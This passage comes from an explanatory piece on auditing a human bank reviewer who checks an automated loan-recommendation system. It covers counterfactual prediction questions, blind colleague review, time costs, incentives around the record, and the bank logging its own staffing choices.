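For the prediction questions, the bank picks four of her decisions at random. After she decides, but before the applicant hears anything, the software hides the file and she predicts whether the system would have made the same recommendation if one fact had been different, such as three years in the applicant's job instead of one. The bank gets the correct answer by running the changed file through the system.

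The bank has to choose changes that reverse the recommendation about half the time. Otherwise Priya could score well by always answering "the same". With balanced questions, someone who guessed on all 48 over 12 weeks would get 31 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 31 is reasonable evidence that she knows something about how the system works. A colleague could ask a few of the questions in person to check she isn't getting help.

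Loan outcomes come closest to what the bank cares about, but they arrive late and are incomplete. A loan may take a year to go bad, and a sensible loan can go bad because the borrower falls ill. If the bank refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. A reviewer judged only on bad loans would therefore have an incentive to send back every doubtful approval and let every refusal stand.

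This is why a colleague also decides five of Priya's files each week, including some refusals, without seeing her decision or the system's recommendation. If they disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, and a third person can look at the file. Agreement is weaker evidence that the decision was right, because people with the same training may miss the same things.

The test files and questions take 53 minutes of Priya's week, or about 3% of her reviewing time. Her colleagues spend more than two hours on them, mostly preparing the planted errors, which take 20 minutes each. If ten reviewers shared the same five errors, the preparation time per reviewer would fall to ten minutes, but word of the errors would spread sooner.

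The bank has to decide in advance what it will use the record for. Priya has little reason to cheat if a missed error leads to a break or a training session, but a strong one if it affects her pay. The bank could keep the detailed timings for 12 weeks and only a summary after that, although an organisation subject to Colorado's three-year rule might need to keep more.

A record that covered only Priya could also lead to the unfairness that Elish describes. So the bank should record its own choices in the same file, which takes almost no work: how many decisions it assigned her, how many hours it gave her, whether it set a target, when it last trained her, and what happened when she complained about the system. If the bank doubles her caseload to 800 without giving her more hours, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each decision, and anyone investigating a bad loan can see who made that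 change.
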